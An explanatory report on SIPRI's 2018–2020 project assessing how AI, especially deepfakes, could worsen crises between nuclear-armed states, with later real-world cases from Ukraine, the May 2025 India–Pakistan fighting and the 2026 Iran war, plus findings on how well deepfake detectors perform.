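# SIPRI's assessment of AI, disinformation and nuclear escalation risk

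## The SIPRI project and the nuclear terms it uses

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute, founded in 1966, that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament from open sources. Between 2018 and 2020 it ran a project called "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability" to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) might change relations between nuclear-armed states, and whether it might make the use of a nuclear weapon more likely. Most of the work dealt with military systems such as missile-warning networks, drones, missile guidance and submarine detection. A small part dealt with whether AI-made video, audio or images could mislead leaders or the public during a crisis between nuclear powers, and what governments might do about it.

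The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the project. SIPRI saw a gap in the existing debate. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which does not cover nuclear arms. More scholars began writing about AI and nuclear weapons from about 2017, but SIPRI found much of their work abstract and centred on the West.

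### Workshops and publications

The first workshop took place in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018. Most of the experts were from Europe, Russia and the United States, but some came from China, India, Israel and Pakistan. After the panels, participants split into smaller groups to discuss how military AI could upset relations between nuclear powers and how states could limit the damage. SIPRI held a workshop on East Asia in Beijing in September 2018 and one on South Asia in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in February 2019. A further workshop in New York brought the regions together.

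*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) lists three purposes for the series: to alert AI and nuclear specialists to a subject few in either field had studied, to let experts from different regions compare their views, and to find out how the effects of AI would differ between regions. The organisers expected large differences. For example, an AI system that barely matters between two states with large, well-protected arsenals might badly frighten a state with a small one.

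Four publications came out of this. Three were volumes titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Vincent Boulanin, a SIPRI researcher, edited the first, a collection of Euro-Atlantic essays published in May 2019. Its 14 contributors included a computer scientist, a Swedish defence researcher, two United Nations disarmament officials and several scholars of nuclear strategy. Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume, which followed in October 2019 with 13 contributors from East Asia, Russia and the United States. SIPRI launched it in Seoul the following February with the Swedish embassy. Topychkanov (2020) edited the third volume, on South Asia, published in April 2020. It had eight contributors, according to SIPRI's summary, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2020).

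The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, was published in June 2020 and written by Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson. It gave SIPRI's own conclusions, whereas the three earlier volumes had also collected the views of outside experts. SIPRI has continued to work in this area and cited the report in a later paper on military AI and nuclear escalation (SIPRI, 2025).

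### Method and limits

The June 2020 report draws on workshop discussions and a survey of public sources. The survey covers how the eight countries that openly declare a nuclear arsenal were adopting military AI: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It leaves out Israel because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

Governments publish AI strategies but had released very little about AI in their nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a state may also exaggerate or play down the advances it does announce. To study North Korea, they had to rely partly on university journal articles about subjects such as detecting network intrusions and steering mobile robots. They found no public evidence that North Korea had applied machine learning to its nuclear weapons.

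The scenarios in which a crisis turns nuclear come largely from the workshops. Authors and participants across the project came from 19 countries and territories, including seven of the eight declared nuclear powers. Participants repeatedly named the eighth, North Korea, as the state most likely to take risks with immature technology. The report usually attributes opinions to unnamed experts ("one Russian expert", "a Chinese expert") and describes agreement without saying how many participants agreed. Nobody tested the scenarios with an experiment or a war game, and the report gives no probabilities for them. It offers informed judgement about which chains of events are possible, with some argument about which are far-fetched.

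The authors wrote that any attempt to assess what recent advances in AI mean for nuclear weapons "can only be speculative for now". They also found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and thought that political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much. Saalman made the same point to the press in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, where Topychkanov cautioned against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing.

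### Strategic stability and escalation

"Strategic stability" is a cold war term with several meanings. Some writers use it for any absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states or, more loosely, for peaceful relations in general. Boulanin and colleagues use it in the narrowest sense, to mean that no country has an incentive to launch a nuclear strike first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms race stability).

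This kind of stability depends on the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Suppose two hostile states each keep some of their missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Neither can disarm the other with a surprise attack, because the submarines would survive and fire back. So neither gains by striking first, and neither has to fire quickly for fear of losing its weapons.

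Stable deterrence requires a state to believe in its own second-strike capability, and that belief can be wrong. A government that mistakenly thinks its rival can now track its submarines has much the same motive to put its missiles on alert as one that is right. The authors therefore expected AI to affect relations between nuclear powers years before anyone fielded the systems in question. False information is relevant for the same reason, since it can change what a government believes without any change in either side's weapons.

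By "nuclear risk" the authors mean the likelihood that someone uses a nuclear weapon. They sort the routes to that outcome into three kinds of escalation, with definitions taken from work by Woodhams and Borrie for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research:

- Accidental escalation is an unintentional increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, beyond a recognised threshold, as the result of an action nobody planned. A technical failure in a warning system could cause it.
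- Inadvertent escalation begins with an intentional act. The state that acts does not foresee that its adversary will take the act as crossing a threshold.
- Deliberate escalation is an intentional step across a recognised threshold, for instance by a state that is losing a conventional war and turns to nuclear weapons to make up for it.

The threshold that concerns SIPRI is the point at which a party to the conflict may end up using its nuclear arsenal.

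One workshop participant described how inadvertent escalation might unfold, with each side acting deliberately but misreading the other. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States detects the change through surveillance and raises its own alert level. The object turns out to be an unarmed surveillance vehicle belonging to a non-nuclear US ally, which had lost control of it and told nobody.

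The authors also classify their main deepfake scenario, in which an outside party uses fakes to set nuclear-armed states against each other, as inadvertent escalation. It fits the definition only loosely, because the definition assumes that one state misread something its adversary really did, whereas a fake can show an event that never happened.

### Early warning, command and control, and alert status

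Early-warning systems are the satellites, radars and other sources a state uses to detect an incoming attack. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order a launch and crews authenticate and carry out the order. During the cold war the United States and the Soviet Union both adopted "launch-on-warning" postures, under which the authorities may order a nuclear reply after detecting an incoming strike but before it lands. That leaves very little time to check the warning. From the 1960s both countries automated parts of the process, hoping that faster detection would give leaders longer to decide. But the sensors and computers of the period produced many false alarms, and both governments kept people in charge of interpreting warnings and deciding on a launch.

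The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983. At about half past midnight, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supervising the system. Within minutes, he and his team checked the alarm against other intelligence but could not confirm whether it was real. Petrov still reported it to his superiors as false, because he knew the system's technical limits and the attack made no sense to him. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later explained.

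The United States had experienced similar scares. On 9 November 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet strike because a software simulation had somehow got into the live warning display. On 3 June 1980, a single failed computer chip produced another phantom attack, in which the number of missiles displayed kept changing. In both cases, officers checked the raw data, which showed no attack.

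Workshop participants disagreed about how reassuring this history was. Some feared that because a warning system built on machine learning would usually perform better than its predecessors, operators would trust it more and check it less. One Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert had learned to compare several independent systems before acting. Others doubted that every nuclear-armed state had the money or the will to do the same.

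The Petrov case is an imperfect guide to disinformation. Petrov was dealing with a malfunction, and he could detect it because the warning it produced was implausible. Someone who sets out to deceive a government will try to make false evidence match what that government already expects to see.

Alert status means how ready a state's nuclear weapons are for launch. When Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020, only Russia and the United States had deployed weapons that they could launch within minutes. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom did not keep theirs on permanent alert. The report gives inconsistent estimates of how long those five would need to launch. One chapter says less than a day for all of them, while another says at least a few days for China, India and Pakistan, which reportedly stored their warheads apart from their missiles. That practice was already changing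 as the three countries began to deploy nuclear weapons at sea. A higher alert leaves leaders less time to find out whether a warning, or a video, is genuine. Rivals may also notice that a state has raised its alert and raise their own, as in the Murmansk example.

### Deepfakes and their place in the report

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, sound recording or image made with machine learning, in which software learns statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. SIPRI's authors mainly had in mind deepfakes made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow devised in 2014.

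A GAN consists of two neural networks trained on the same material, such as thousands of pictures of one politician. The generator produces new pictures in the same style, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The results are used to train both networks, so the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes and the generator gets better at producing fakes that pass. After many rounds, if the training goes well, the discriminator can no longer distinguish them, and the generator can produce pictures of the politician in scenes that never took place. The same approach works for sound and video.

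A finished fake of this kind has already got past the automatic detector that helped to train it, though a different detector may still catch it. Boulanin noted in 2019 that GANs also have harmless and even protective uses, such as generating extra data to train other AI systems. The 2020 report gives the example of air defences, where synthetic data could help software distinguish a commercial airliner from a strategic bomber.

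Deepfakes take up very little of the 2020 report, which runs to 145 numbered pages. The main passages are a paragraph on information warfare in chapter 2, a scenario of about a page in chapter 4, and two proposed measures in chapter 5, one on research into detecting fakes and the other on limiting their use against nuclear command and control. The conclusions also briefly mention North Korea's possible interest in the technology. The executive summary, the four closing recommendations and SIPRI's press release do not mention deepfakes. In the Euro-Atlantic volume, one of the 15 chapters, by Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, discusses influence campaigns against people who work with nuclear weapons, alongside cyberattacks.

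## How SIPRI's authors thought fakes could worsen a nuclear crisis, 2019–2020

SIPRI's project first covered manipulation at length in a chapter by Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae in the Euro-Atlantic volume of May 2019. Earlier writers on AI and nuclear weapons had mostly asked what might go wrong if a state put machine learning into its launch and delivery systems. Avin and Amadae looked at equipment and people further from the weapons.

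Avin and Amadae began with two requirements of nuclear deterrence. People with authority must always be able to detect an attack and launch a reply, and people without authority must never be able to launch. Many computer systems help meet these requirements, including satellites that relay messages and images, and simulators that planners use to test strategies. Avin and Amadae also counted the networks that supply news to the public and civilian officials, because news can influence decisions in a crisis. Militaries had tightened security around their central command systems and were reluctant to use machine learning there, but were more likely to introduce it in outlying systems.

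Avin and Amadae conceded that it is often hard to describe how compromising one peripheral system could lead to an unauthorised launch. But they worried that a patient, well-funded adversary would have many such systems to explore. It could also target people, including weapons crews, maintenance contractors, officials who set budgets and campaigners who try to change public opinion about nuclear arms.

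### A campaign to weaken a rival's nuclear forces

One of the chapter's two scenarios describes an influence operation, an organised attempt to change what a public or its leaders believe or decide. In it, country A wants to reduce the money and talent available to country B's nuclear forces, or to make country B less likely to answer an ambiguous or threatening situation with a nuclear strike.

Country A begins by choosing whom to influence. The targets might be elected officials who vote on budgets, senior officers who write escalation plans, or young people considering a career in the nuclear forces. It then works out which beliefs guide these people's decisions, where those beliefs come from and which ones an outsider could change. Open societies with large online publics offer the most opportunities.

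Next, country A builds a profile of each target from the websites they visit, the groups they belong to and their public statements. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter, and the advertising firms that worked with them, held much of this information. Country A can then send adverts, direct messages and news stories, measure how people react, and keep refining the versions that work. Cautious people might see accounts of past nuclear accidents. Voters who favour small government might read about the cost of the arsenal, and possible recruits might receive other job offers.

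Deepfakes are one more kind of content the campaign could use at this stage. Avin and Amadae thought a fake video would work best on people already inclined to believe it, and described methods for identifying such videos as being in their infancy. But the campaign could do without fakes, because nuclear accidents have happened and arsenals are expensive, so much of the material could be true.

States have tried to manipulate one another since the cold war. The authors treated this as an existing kind of threat that machine learning makes cheaper to mount, because software can write and test thousands of tailored messages that once required a large staff. Software can also disguise the sender. In the chapter's other scenario, about breaking into military computers, the attacker takes over a third party's insecure machines and makes its traffic resemble ordinary network traffic. A government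 that cannot tell who is behind an operation has trouble responding to it, and an attacker who expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back.

A campaign that makes country B less willing to use nuclear weapons can still be dangerous because of what each side then believes. Deterrence works only if country A expects country B to retaliate. If A thinks its campaign has weakened B's resolve, it may take risks it would otherwise have avoided, and it may be wrong about B. Country B can also misjudge its own position. Avin and Amadae argued that a state unsure whether digital attacks have damaged its forces might make reckless threats out of false confidence, or feel so exposed that it considers striking first.

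They made that argument mainly about hidden flaws in computers, but they also included broad information campaigns among the operations that undermine deterrence and that states should therefore give up. The argument is plausible for information campaigns but harder to demonstrate, because an engineer can inspect a computer for signs of intrusion, while nobody can easily measure whether foreign messages have changed an official's mind.

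### Deepfakes and fake satellite images

Frank Sauer, who wrote another chapter in the same volume, was more worried about misperception during a crisis. He feared that deepfake videos, some generated in real time, could spread online while leaders were making decisions about nuclear weapons. He assumed that various non-state groups could make them. He pointed out that the US president of the day communicated mainly through Twitter, that false news was already common online and that North Korea had nuclear weapons. Even so, he saw deepfakes as a new form of an old problem and considered the risk less immediate than the threat that better conventional weapons would pose to nuclear forces.

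Saalman's introduction to the East Asian volume mentions deepfakes twice, first in connection with diplomacy. Saalman wrote that confidence-building measures, the notifications and exchanges states use to try to reduce mistrust, might not be achievable even in the long term in an atmosphere of distrust and alleged deepfakes. On this view, fakes do harm well before any crisis, because governments that doubt what they see and hear have less reason to accept each other's assurances.

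Her second mention is about North Korea, which she thought might be preparing for more operations that used deepfakes and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a machine learning system learns from. She based this on two chapters about the country's research, which covered speech recognition, sound classification, face and fingerprint recognition, and neural networks for robots and cyber operations. Recognising voices takes some of the skills needed to imitate them, but none of the projects she listed was about making fakes, so she was inferring from the country's general ability.

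In the South Asian volume, edited by Topychkanov, Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher in Brussels, wrote that AI could produce convincing fake satellite images of a state building or moving missile launchers. These might deceive armed forces as well as the public. Militaries were already using AI to search real satellite images for such activity. Verbruggen feared that a fake could cause public outrage and calls for retaliation, and that networks of automated accounts could then spread it further and make the anger look more widespread than it was. She thought AI would make such a crisis harder to manage, but did not think it would be the main cause. Her chapter explains how a fake could put pressure on a government without deceiving it, which Sauer's chapter does not.

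### Forged orders, tainted sources and poisoned data

Boulanin and colleagues brought these ideas together in one paragraph of their 2020 report, describing three ways an adversary could use machine learning to mislead a nuclear-armed state.

The most direct and dramatic of the three possibilities is a forged order. A fake recording or video of a commander might trick weapon operators into launching, or into doing nothing while their country was under attack. This is probably the least likely of the three to succeed, because crews do not act on a familiar voice or face alone. In the United States, a president who orders a launch proves their identity with a code, and missile crews check the order against codes kept in a safe, so a forger would need the codes too. Avin and Amadae add that where two people must act together to arm a weapon, an attacker has to win over or deceive both. They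 also note that cryptography can make some narrow parts of a system practically impossible to break, but stress that nobody could guarantee this for the whole network of nuclear computers and staff.

A forged instruction to hold fire might have a slightly better chance of working, since it would only need to cause delay. But none of the escalation scenarios that Boulanin and colleagues later developed involves a forged order.

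Fakes could also corrupt the information that reaches senior decision-makers. Their usual sources might carry false reports, or false opinions that seem to come from sensible people. Codes and two-person rules can't stop a deceived leader from issuing a valid order, because they establish only that the order came from the right person, not whether that person had good reasons for giving it.

The last of the three is data poisoning. If a state used machine learning to process its intelligence and surveillance data, an adversary could tamper with the data to make the state's warning systems perform badly. The systems might learn to ignore a real attack or report one that was not happening. Avin and Amadae also discuss "adversarial examples", which exploit a related weakness after training is over. These are inputs designed so that a system reliably misreads them, for example by mistaking one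 object in an image for another. Researchers had studied the problem for several years without finding a robust solution.

This danger depends on whether states use machine learning for early warning and how much they rely on any one system. The Russian expert who told SIPRI's workshops that states compare several warning systems before acting also said they would probably combine machine learning systems with different algorithms and training data, so an attacker who corrupted one would still have to deal with the rest. Another expert wanted to keep the people who run warning systems separate from those who authorise a launch. But participants also expected automated systems to become so complex that operators would struggle to distinguish a malfunction from deliberate interference, and an operator who cannot explain an alarm may find it hard to dismiss.

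Boulanin and colleagues also considered a state that used machine learning to predict an enemy attack from its intelligence data. Participants doubted that this would work, because no one has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945 and programmers would have to train the system on war games. They expected leaders to seek confirmation from human sources, or to wait until a missile launch was detected, before acting on such a forecast. The same caution would protect a government against a poisoned system, provided it had time to check other sources.

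### The third-party scenario

In the report's main deepfake scenario, an outsider, either a state or a group, tries to turn nuclear-armed states against each other. Boulanin and colleagues placed it in a wider discussion of ambiguity. Fakes let someone create ambiguity on purpose, but AI also creates some without anyone intending it. For example, a drone that flies itself looks much the same from outside as one that a pilot controls remotely.

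The scenario begins with fake evidence that chemical or biological weapons have killed US soldiers during an operation in Syria. US nuclear doctrine could permit a nuclear response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction, so people on social media, and perhaps journalists, start discussing whether the United States will retaliate. The outsider then releases fake videos or recorded speech suggesting that the United States has put its nuclear forces on high alert. Other nuclear-armed states respond by raising their own alert levels.

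The US government is well placed to refute the opening fake, because commanders can find out whether their own soldiers are alive. But the public can't check, and in the scenario a public argument about retaliation is enough to make the next fake believable. The kind of outrage Verbruggen described could help the forger here, especially if automated accounts exaggerated it.

The fake alert is aimed at foreign governments, which could not check it by asking their own commanders and would have to compare the video with information about US forces from satellites and other sources. A government that feared a surprise attack might be reluctant to treat a lack of visible preparations as proof of safety. Saalman had found this fear in both China and Russia, which worried about failing to detect a disarming strike in time.

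If a rival raised its alert level in response to a fake, the United States would see a real change in that rival's forces and might respond, as it does to Russia's higher alert in the Murmansk example. Showing that the original video was false would not automatically lower the alert levels. The report's scenario ends with the higher alerts and does not describe further steps towards a launch.

Boulanin and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that anyone could carry out this plan. Making convincing deepfakes required technical expertise and data. The fakes would also have little effect without a communication campaign, which might use AI to find people who would believe them or could pass them on to a large audience. Running such a campaign required practical knowledge that was hard to acquire.

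This is compatible with Sauer's view that non-state groups could easily make deepfakes, because the two judgements concern different tasks. A small group might be able to produce a video but not to make several governments take it seriously. Unlike the need for an audience, the cost of making a fake depends on the state of the technology, so it is the part of SIPRI's argument most likely to become outdated.

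Workshop participants suggested that some armed groups would benefit from tension between nuclear powers. The report names Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group with a reported interest in keeping India and Pakistan hostile to each other. The authors thought it debatable whether such a group could run a sophisticated disinformation campaign, and noted that it had more conventional ways to cause trouble. In February 2019, a suicide attack claimed by Jaish-e-Mohammed killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and led India and Pakistan to carry out airstrikes on each other's territory. The confrontation stayed well below the nuclear level, and reportedly neither country changed the alert status of its nuclear weapons.

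### Whether exposure would come in time

SIPRI's authors thought deepfakes of this kind were unlikely to be enough to bring about the use of nuclear weapons, mainly because nuclear-armed states should have enough intelligence resources to "eventually discredit these fakes". But they added that fakes could cause a great deal of uncertainty and tension in a short time.

Boulanin and colleagues credit the Syria example, the reassurance and the warning to *Artificial intelligence and nuclear command and control*, an April 2019 blog post by Mark Fitzpatrick for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. So the scenario and the main argument for not worrying too much about it are not independent findings. The workshops later discussed how feasible the scenario was and who might attempt it.

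Participants from India and Pakistan were less reassured. They expected some nuclear-armed states to cope with disinformation better than others, and pointed out that a single state that believed a fake could set off a nuclear crisis. Their objection weakens an argument based on what intelligence services can do in general, because the risk depends more on the least prepared government than on the average one. India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems at the time, which would have left them with fewer independent ways to check an alarming report.

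The danger of a fake also depends on which state it deceives. In a discussion of drones, a Pakistani participant said that Pakistan would be more likely than India to escalate inadvertently. India had stronger conventional forces and a no-first-use policy, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Pakistan had signalled that it might use them in response to a conventional attack. A fake that convinced Pakistan's leaders that an Indian ground offensive had begun could therefore be more dangerous than one that convinced India's leaders of a Pakistani offensive.

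A fake video would not make missiles appear on radar, so it would be unlikely on its own to force a government to decide within minutes whether to launch on warning. It could more easily affect earlier decisions, such as whether to raise the alert level or move forces. Governments usually have more time to check the facts before those decisions, but leaders may also make them more readily, because a higher alert can seem like a sensible precaution while the facts are unclear. A fake could influence these decisions even if analysts exposed it the next day.

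Several contributors expected military AI to shorten the time available for decisions. Verbruggen noted that planning software had already greatly reduced the time needed to deploy forces in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and she feared that faster conflicts would leave less time to consult civilian leaders. In 2025, SIPRI warned that AI outside nuclear weapon systems could compress decision-making in a crisis, and that unexplained recommendations from AI decision-support software could bias a leader towards acting. Detection of fakes would then have to speed up just to keep pace with faster decisions. The estimates in the 2020 scenario do not cover how long it would take to expose a fake, or how long leaders would wait.

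Boulanin and colleagues thought that several destabilising conditions would have to coincide before any of their scenarios became real, so they doubted that AI alone would trigger nuclear use. The Syria scenario, for example, would need governments that already distrusted each other and had few reliable ways to communicate. Contributors to the South Asian volume also did not expect AI systems to cause a nuclear war in their region in the foreseeable future. Topychkanov explained that India and Pakistan had so far used AI for few military purposes. This is more reassuring about AI-enabled weapons than about deepfakes, because an outsider could use deepfakes against a government that had no military AI.

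## Fakes in real crises since 2020, and what they show about the scenarios

In December 2016, before deepfakes were a concern in nuclear policy, a false text-only story drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister. A website called AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The story quoted a man who had left that post seven months earlier and had said no such thing. Pakistan's minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry publicly called the story false, and neither country is known to have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

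Asif fell for a page of text with an obvious mistake in it, so even a crude fake could fool a minister. But he only posted an angry reply. His case is a baseline for the later ones, in which forgers had AI to help them.

### Ukraine and Russia, 2022–2023

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. It was poorly made, and the head did not sit properly on the body. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky posted a rebuttal the same day the video was published. In February, Russia had already put its nuclear forces on what President Vladimir Putin called a special mode of combat duty, so the video could not have caused that step.

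On 5 June 2023, hackers got radio and television stations in Russian border regions to carry a fake speech in Putin's voice announcing a Ukrainian invasion, martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin called it a forgery the same day. Some listeners believed it, according to Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025). Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was an external reviewer of SIPRI's 2020 report. No government is known to have changed its nuclear alert level in response to either video.

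Both forgers had impersonated the person best able to deny the message, which helps explain why the fakes were discredited in less than a day. A false claim about an enemy's secret preparations is harder to disprove. In October 2022, Russia's defence minister telephoned several Western counterparts and accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France rejected the accusation within a day, and international inspectors later found no sign of such work at the sites they visited in Ukraine.

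In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia and that Putin used deepfakes as part of it. But a named minister made the main accusation by telephone. The accusation also came from a nuclear-armed state already at war, whereas the deceiver in SIPRI's scenario was an outsider.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are the best test of the scenarios so far, because SIPRI's workshop participants had worried about these two countries. Gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, Pakistan retaliated, and both sides announced a halt on 10 May. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan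 and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, traces how old war footage, video game clips and AI-made images circulated on both sides throughout.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, collected 1,200 posts from X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for its report *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025). It found that recycled pictures and video were the most common kind of false material from both India and Pakistan. Users passed off images of bombings in Gaza as Indian strikes, and images of a plane crash in Philadelphia as an Indian aircraft carrier destroying Karachi's port. The researchers started from claims that fact-checkers had already identified, so their sample can't show what share of all posts was false.

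AI-made material was less common, but some of it was widely viewed. One AI-made image of a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins received 9.6 million views on X and still had no correction when the researchers wrote. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 had a Community Note, a correction written by other users.

The best-documented deepfake showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traces the footage to a real press conference of 27 December 2024, with a synthetic voice added. On 8 May, News18 Bangla broadcast part of the fake video, and the Times of India, the Statesman and the Free Press Journal published stories based on it. All four later withdrew or rewrote their reports.

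At least one account on X had warned the same day that the video looked altered, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published its finding at 1.15 p.m. on 9 May, in Chatterjee (2025), *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. Careful checks took about a day to appear, in a four-day conflict. Nighat Dad, who heads the Digital Rights Foundation, called the video "one of the most convincing deepfakes I've seen", in remarks carried by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster.

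The video was a weak test of whether a fake can cause escalation, despite its success. It gave Indians reason to celebrate and Pakistanis reason to lose heart, and the faked general urged dialogue and said that Pakistan did not believe in war.

Other false claims that week could have done more harm. Several Indian outlets reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. Others used a picture of a 2023 naval drill to report an attack on Karachi, and Indian government minister Kiren Rijiju shared one of those posts. Pakistan's state news agency reported that India had fired six ballistic missiles and that five landed on the Indian city of Amritsar. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) calls that claim entirely fictitious.

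Losing its capital or a main port might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons first. But Pakistan's leaders could find out for themselves whether Islamabad had fallen. The false reports mostly described events on the territory of the government they might have alarmed, and that government was best placed to check them.

One campaign was explicitly about nuclear danger. Around midnight on 12 May, two days after the fighting had stopped, several large Indian accounts published almost identical posts claiming a radiation leak in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic and, in one case, a forged government letter. The International Atomic Energy Agency said within days that no leak had occurred.

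Neither government announced a change in its nuclear alert status. The nearest thing to a nuclear signal came on 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Asif, who was again defence minister, then said no such meeting had taken place or was planned. Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases that morning are enough to explain the announcement without assuming that fakes influenced it.

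Nobody has shown that an outside state or group was behind the false material. Much of it came from partisans who were open about it. One Indian account told its more than 460,000 followers to spread any news that hurt Pakistan, "true or false". Pakistan's government lifted its long ban on X during the crisis and praised internet users for countering Indian propaganda. An altered clip that circulated after the ceasefire was closer to SIPRI's scenario. In it, President Donald Trump appeared to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on civilians. The clip had been watched more than 344,000 times on Facebook by 27 May, when Full Fact published *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025).

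### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, military sites and leaders. The United States is a declared nuclear power and Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. False footage spread at once. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that it included satellite images that purported to show damage to US forces. Maaike Verbruggen had warned of forged satellite images in SIPRI's South Asian volume. Iran's state-controlled Tehran Times shared an AI-made picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, according to the US fact-checking site PolitiFact.

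The case most relevant to SIPRI's argument used a still image rather than video. On the morning of 5 August, an anonymous account based in India posted a statement attributed to Ahmad Vahidi, commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Iran would pursue nuclear weapons for as long as the United States and Israel had them. There is no evidence that he said it. Ifeng's *Is Iran developing a nuclear bomb?* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation, describes the post as a photograph of Vahidi beside a cartoonish, AI-made mushroom cloud, with spelling and grammar mistakes in the English.

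Other accounts repeated the quotation, and then Israel's Channel 14 presented it in English as Iran's first admission that it was building a bomb. Within hours, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited it in a speech in Jerusalem. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, reposted it, and Fox News discussed it on air. Senator Rick Scott wrote that it showed why Trump had been right to attack Iran, according to ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu, Fox News* (2026).

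ynet, an Israeli news site, had already looked for a speech, transcript or agency report behind the quotation and found none. It published its findings within four days of the original post. Waltz's post disappeared, and Fox News told viewers that the quotation was "unverified and inaccurate", as Stephen, in *From India to Israel to US*, recounts for Gulf News. Netanyahu's spokesman did not explain to the New York Times how it had got into the speech.

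It was more than an embarrassment because three days earlier Trump had stopped all attacks on Iran to give peace talks a chance. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, thought someone had written the quotation to wreck those talks. If he was right, someone, possibly an outsider, was trying to prolong a war involving a nuclear-armed state, but nobody knows who wrote it. As in 2016, officials responded with statements, and neither ynet nor Stephen reports any resulting military order or change in nuclear alert.

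The same war also showed that fakes can help people deny real events, a problem that SIPRI's deepfake scenario leaves out. A strike on the first day hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and, according to officials, killed more than 170 people, mostly children. Preliminary investigations pointed to the United States. Someone then circulated an AI-made picture of a backpack to illustrate the deaths. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher on Iran, told PolitiFact that exposing such fakes helped people who denied the bombing had happened. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, which she and Afsaneh Rigot published in July 2026, describes generative AI as a way for every side to replace documented facts with lasting doubt. In a nuclear crisis, the same doubt could lead a government to dismiss true evidence, including an adversary's honest attempt to reassure it.

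### Skill, cost and detection

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues were reassured by the expertise and data that a convincing deepfake required. But in January 2023, Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any actor in a conflict could generate realistic audio and video of an opponent's leaders, and that falling computing costs would make the problem worse.

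The fake video of the Pakistani spokesman shows how little a forger now has to do. A detection tool from the company Hive rated the sound as 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated but the pictures as only 3 per cent likely, because the pictures were almost entirely real. Forgers can get the material for such a fake from any public figure's televised press conferences.

That result also shows how a detector can mislead, since anyone who had tested only the pictures would have judged the video genuine. Detectors do not always agree, either. NewsMeter's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* consulted seven audio classifiers, and five returned a high score for a synthetic voice. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier laboratory tests, a standard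 measure of how well the detectors told real from fake fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial tools did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

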